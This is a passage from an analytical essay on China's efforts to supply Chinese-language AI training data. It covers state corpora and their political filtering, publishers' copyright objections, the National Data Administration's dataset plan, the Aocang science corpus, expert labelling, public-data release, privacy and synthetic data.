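Both descriptions can be true of the same corpus, but they differ on how to treat culturally Chinese text that departs from the official line. Someone whose only aim was to protect Chinese culture would keep a Hong Kong novelist's work or a dissident's memoir. Li Dong's hard constraint would exclude at least the memoir. He also wants the national corpus to be a reference for checking and correcting the viewpoints in other Chinese corpora. Buyl and colleagues defend home-grown models by drawing on the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who argues for open competition between political viewpoints. That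 argument supports having Chinese models alongside American ones, but it counts against a single standard for all models in China.

Li Dong also proposes promoting the corpus on data platforms around the world until it becomes the basic Chinese training data for everyone's models. Waight and colleagues believe state media's influence on foreign models has so far been largely unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to seek it deliberately. Li Dong had recommended something close to that two years earlier, presenting the corpus as a public good, free and open to all.

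This matters more for smaller languages, because official text can make up much more of what exists. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up 17.8 per cent of all web data in Uyghur, the language of a largely Muslim people in western China. That figure may include state media from other countries. Still, a developer who gathers more Uyghur text from the web will also gather a good deal of government writing, and Uyghur speakers may not recognise the result as their own culture.

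## Better datasets, data labelling and open public data

The remedies linked with Wu's name are better datasets, data labelling and open public data, although no dated statement by him proposing them has been found and no source connects him with the policies below. The premise is that China has plenty of data but too little in usable form, and official totals are consistent with this. Yu Xiaohui (2026), the president of CAICT, reports in *加快构建适配人工智能发展的高质量数据供给体系* that China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, about 27 per cent of the world's total. AI training and inference (the running of finished models) used 199 exabytes, less than 0.4 per cent of China's output. Much of the rest is probably video, sensor readings and machine logs, which would be of little use for training a language model.

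### Why usable Chinese text is hard to get

WeChat and Douyin keep their users' posts from outside developers. In *人工智能就绪的公共语料库*, Zheng Lei and Yang Tao (2026), two public administration scholars at Fudan University, argue that because of such barriers, developers can no longer gather a large corpus cheaply by scraping. Companies also hesitate to share their own collections. Li Xingteng and colleagues explain that the origin and ownership of the text are often unclear, which makes releasing it legally risky, and that each company prefers to collect data for its own use.

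Publishers have started to object openly. In March 2026, Huaxia Publishing House published a new translation of two Taoist classics whose copyright page forbids AI training. The publisher told Shen Zhao (*“禁止将本书用于人工智能训练”引热议*, 2026) that such a ban is very hard to enforce and mainly states its position. Anyone can buy a printed book and scan it. But the ban may still help in court, because an AI company could no longer claim that it didn't know or had implied permission. At a Beijing forum in June, publishers from 26 countries and regions asked for fair payment and a way to trace which works a model has used, according to Xinhua's *Publishing forum explores opportunities, challenges as AI reshapes industry* (2026).

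Government bodies hold a great deal of text that outsiders never see, including policy papers, enforcement records and exchanges with citizens. Some of it exists only on paper.

Older web pages are disappearing as well. *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'* (Yuan, 2024) describes a widely shared WeChat post by He Jiayan, which reported that nearly everything published on Chinese portals, blogs and forums between 1995 and 2005 was gone. He Jiayan had searched for famous businessmen and found almost nothing from those years. He partly blamed companies that closed unprofitable platforms and had no commercial reason to keep an archive. Censorship also removes text, including He's own post, which disappeared from WeChat within a day, according to the China Media Project. Some of the older pages may still be online, since a search engine can drop a page that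 still exists, but a developer who relies on crawling would have trouble finding them either way.

Each remedy addresses only some of these causes. Open public data would release what the agencies hold. A dataset programme can get text from publishers by paying them, and from platforms if their owners agree to sell. Labelling doesn't give access to any of these sources, although experts produce some new text when they write answers for a model. None of the three restores a deleted forum, and the official quality rules would exclude some censored text even if somebody had saved a copy.

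### From raw text to a training set

On 28 August 2025, six state institutes working under the National Data Administration published guidelines for building high-quality datasets. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists the guidelines' six processes: defining the data required, planning, collection, preprocessing, labelling, and validation with a model. For a text corpus, most of the work is in the last four.

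Dataset builders collect material by crawling websites, licensing archives or scanning books. Software then has to extract the text, discarding menus and advertisements from web pages and recognising the characters in scans.

Preprocessing includes removing duplicates, because the same news story may appear on hundreds of sites and a model trained on it hundreds of times tends to memorise it. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method splits each document into short overlapping runs of characters, then divides the number of different runs that two documents share by the number that occur in either. For example, 长江在上海附近流入东海 (the Yangtze flows into the East China Sea near Shanghai) and a version ending in 大海 ("the sea") each have ten two-character runs. They share eight of the twelve different runs, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If the similarity is above a chosen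 threshold, the software keeps only one copy. Real systems use longer runs and compress them into short fingerprints, because comparing billions of pages pair by pair is impractical.

Filtering removes spam, garbled characters and personal details. Developers usually apply simple rules first, then a trained scoring model like the one used for the OpenCSG corpus. They also adjust the proportions of the different kinds of text that remain. Li Xingteng and colleagues describe how DeepSeek built the corpus for its first language model by removing duplicates, filtering and remixing, which left about 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English. Two versions later, DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger proportion of mathematics and code.

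Once data has been labelled, inspectors can evaluate it directly for accuracy, completeness, timeliness and consistency, or a developer can train a model on it and measure whether the model improves. The second test costs more but is far more informative, because even a perfectly clean dataset may contain nothing the model hasn't already learned.

The official definition of a high-quality dataset is partly political. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) describes technical standards from August 2025 that require, among other things, large scale, robust security and a "correct" viewpoint. The data must not contain anything that violates socialist core values. A dataset could therefore fail to meet the standards even if it would make a model more accurate.

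### What the national dataset programme is building

The main policy is a plan for datasets in particular industries. The National Data Administration's draft *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) appeared on 15 April, with one week for comments. The final version is dated 3 June and came out on 8 June. In August, The Next Web described the plan as a nationwide effort to build validated datasets by 2028.

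The final text, which Yicai (2026) reprints in *国家数据局印发实施方案，推进行业高质量数据集建设行动*, covers 19 sectors, from farming and healthcare to public security, and five newer fields such as robotics and self-driving cars. Its goals for the end of 2028 are "a number of" datasets proven in use, along with model applications, specialised companies, tools and standards. It sets no figure for any of these and no goal for the amount of Chinese text.

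Two changes from the draft affect the supply of text. The draft proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright", which would have let developers train on more books without permission. The final plan instead calls for better rules on licensing and revenue sharing. That should please publishers, but it makes text more expensive, especially for small developers. The administration also deleted a warning to local governments against rushing to set up labelling zones and building low-grade copies of each other's projects.

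The programme is less concerned with Chinese-language text than the debate over the 1.3 per cent figure would suggest. Yu Xiaohui writes that the main problem has shifted from too little data to the lack of a systematic supply. Developers now put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training rewards its successes, so they want records of agents using tools, making mistakes and correcting them. He also writes that language models are trained on trillions of tokens, while most collections of robot movements number in the millions. He asks for more support for valuable open datasets in Chinese, but only in one sentence near the end of a long article.

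Buyers seem to have similar priorities. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of datasets that organisations want, opens with first-person video of hands handling objects, three-dimensional design files and data from robot grippers. Qiu Haifeng (2026) reports in *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* that a November meeting to guide the administration's work concluded that model companies' concern has shifted from whether data exists to whether there is enough of the right data. Most of this effort would be needed even if much more of the web were in Chinese.

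### Aocang, a corpus of science

The Aocang corpus fits the argument about Chinese text much better. The National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched it on 17 July 2026 with nearly a hundred partner institutions, and named it after an imperial granary. In *中国科学院建科技语料“粮仓”，给AI喂“好粮”*, Zhao Guangli (2026) puts its sources at more than 320 petabytes of scientific data, 150 million papers, 120 million patents and 5 million books. These figures are for the raw material, not the finished corpus. One general collection feeds seven subject collections, which supply smaller sets for particular uses.

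The library says that Aocang has already supplied several batches of data to Panshi, the academy's own science model, and that the data markedly improved Panshi's scientific reasoning, but it gives no test scores or comparison with a model trained without the data. Ant Group's medical model also uses the corpus, and the team is preparing to supply general models such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. It would be better evidence of the data's value than the launch announcement if those companies ran their own tests and then paid for more batches.

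It is also unclear how much of Aocang is in Chinese. Researchers around the world, including Chinese ones, publish much of their work in English, so many of the 150 million papers are probably in English. The corpus could make Chinese models better at chemistry without improving their Chinese.

In October the library started an alliance of 50 organisations around Aocang and released 42 standards for preparing scientific text and data. Its backers acknowledged difficulties to Guangming Daily, whose *大模型要“读懂”科学需要怎样的科技语料？* (2026) reports that valuable material is still scattered and licensing arrangements are incomplete. Li Mengli, the library's party secretary, said that cooperation means redividing the benefits. Some of the data also touches on national security. Even within the state's own research system, therefore, owning the sources does not guarantee permission to train on them.

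### Labelling moves from tags to expertise

Data labellers have traditionally done tasks such as drawing a box around a car in a photograph or marking a product review as positive or negative. This work takes little training and pays badly. Chinese policy now favours a different kind of labelling, such as a doctor writing out how she got from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis.

Officials want more process labelling, where experts judge each step of a solution as well as the result. Suppose a model calculates a worker's severance pay in five steps and gets it wrong because the third step applied the wrong province's wage cap. A process label would identify that step, so training could correct it and leave the sound ones alone, whereas a label on the final answer would record only that it was wrong. Process labels are expensive and few people can provide them, but they are one way to teach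 a model knowledge that nobody has published.

The National Development and Reform Commission (2025) and three other bodies issued the national policy. They want the data-labelling industry to be growing by more than 20 per cent a year by 2027, with a group of influential companies and several regional labelling bases. Huanqiu's *国家首次系统谋划 这一新兴产业年均复合增长率将超20%* puts the industry's size in 2023 at about 80 billion yuan. Four years of growth at 20 per cent would bring that to roughly 166 billion. Under the policy, officials are also to draw up a directory of public data that needs labelling and buy labelling services, so the state would create part of the demand.

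The policy treats labelling as high-tech work for educated people rather than a cottage industry of poorly paid annotators, according to a note by the Georgetown University centre that translated it. The work so far appears to fall somewhere between the two. According to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people in labelling and have handled more than 119 petabytes, or about 850 gigabytes per person. As plain Chinese text, that would be some 280 billion characters each, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, so most of the data must be images, video or sensor data, or software must have done most of the work.

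Software will certainly do more of the labelling. The June 2026 plan promotes three arrangements: a model labels and people correct it, people label and a model checks them, or one model labels and another checks. The last is the cheapest but also the riskiest for Chinese material, since two models that both learned little about local law may make the same mistake. The plan would also certify industry experts as labellers. It encourages new graduates to take up labelling as flexible employment too, but they usually lack the expertise that process labelling requires.

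### What public data could add

Government bodies hold many of the local facts that translation from English cannot supply, but the datasets they have released so far are poorly suited to language models. Zheng and Yang explain that most are tables made for ordinary software, and that the people who compiled them removed the background and reasoning. For example, a table might record that a city refused 212 building permits in a year. A model would learn more from the 212 letters explaining the refusals, but those are much harder to release.

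Zheng and Yang describe four ways to use such material. Agencies can share it among themselves to train models for government work, release it openly, license an operator to process it and sell the results, or build a corpus jointly with companies, universities and the public. Open release is the fairest to small developers, but it suits only material that is safe for anyone to use. Licensing gives agencies and operators a reason to do the expensive cleaning, but a few large companies may end up as the only buyers. Zheng and Yang object to this because taxpayers have already paid for the data. They want the body in charge to publish who makes the decisions, where the data came from and who uses it, even if the corpus stays closed.

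Privacy is the most obvious obstacle. Software can delete names and identity numbers from a police report, but if the report describes an unusual accident in a small county, the neighbours will still know who it is about. Removing more detail protects people better but leaves the model less to learn from. The standards that Hoffman describes rate data from organisations' internal systems as highly sensitive and public papers and official documents as low in sensitivity, but the internal records contain most of the unpublished expertise.

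Secrecy and copyright restrict the supply further. Agencies tend to hold files back because an official may lose her job for releasing a harmful one but risks little by releasing nothing. The draft plan promised to excuse officials who had taken proper care. Statutes and official decisions are some of the safest text to train on because Chinese copyright law does not protect them, but an agency's files also contain consultants' reports, photographs and other works that belong to someone else.

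Previous attempts to make agencies share data give little reason to expect quick results. The National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, for 2024 to 2026, was already meant to break down bureaucratic barriers to the flow of data. Hoffman traces the current formula for a national system, "physically distributed but logically centralized", back to a 2015 policy. Agencies keep their data, while a central system lists it and connects users to it. A national dataset platform of this kind began a trial in April 2026. Users can search its catalogue, but listing a dataset there doesn't oblige an agency to share it.

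Hoffman is more concerned that the same connections will strengthen social control. The final plan added social credit, the system for rating the trustworthiness of people and companies, to the draft's list of sectors, and the law requires data exchanges to give the security services data on demand. Linking police, court and tax records raises this problem and would improve a model's Chinese much less than publishing old regulations for everyone to download, which does not raise it.

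### Whether the remedies are worth their cost

The criticism that state collections are too small to matter beside the web is fair for the 120-gigabyte Basic Corpus but may not be for Aocang. If a book averages 150,000 words and a paper 5,000, Aocang's books and papers hold about 1.5 trillion words, roughly a tenth of the number of tokens in DeepSeek-V3's corpus. Much of that text may be in English or under copyright, but books and papers on that scale are still worth having. In post-training, even a few thousand good answers on local law could make a visible difference.

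The worry that officials will chase volume has more behind it. The administration reports its progress in numbers of datasets and petabytes:

| Date | High-quality datasets | Total volume | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 PB | 11 TB |
| March 2026 | over 116,000 | over 960 PB | 8 TB |
| June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 PB | 13 TB |

Between March and June 2026 the number of datasets rose by about 3 per cent and their volume by 63 per cent. A few very large new collections or a change in how officials count could explain the difference. Little of the data can be text, because DeepSeek-V3's entire corpus would take up about 65 terabytes at four or five bytes per token, and the national total is more than 20,000 times larger. A local government that wants to look successful can add petabytes of video far more easily than it can clean a provincial archive.

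The plan does require validation in real applications and proposes common tests whose results would count nationwide. These tests would help a good deal if officials published the scores, including those of datasets that made no difference. But the administration dropped its warning against redundant projects just as the numbers were rising, which suggests it is more worried about building too little than too much.

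Synthetic data, which models or simulators generate, might make some of this collecting unnecessary. Li Xingteng and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games from synthetic data it generated by playing against itself. The rules determined who won, so every game came with a reliable label. Mathematics problems with checkable answers and code with automatic tests work in much the same way. Simulators can also produce scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film, and the June plan encourages this.

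Synthetic text about a subject such as funerals in rural Hunan cannot be checked for accuracy against a set of rules. Li Xingteng and colleagues warn of bias and noise in synthetic data and treat it as a supplement to real data. For Chinese text, its best use may be to rework genuine documents, for instance by turning a housing regulation into a hundred questions and answers. This gives a model more practice with a fact but still requires the original regulation. Dialects are harder, because a model trained on little Cantonese or Hokkien will write it badly, and training on its own output would reinforce the errors.
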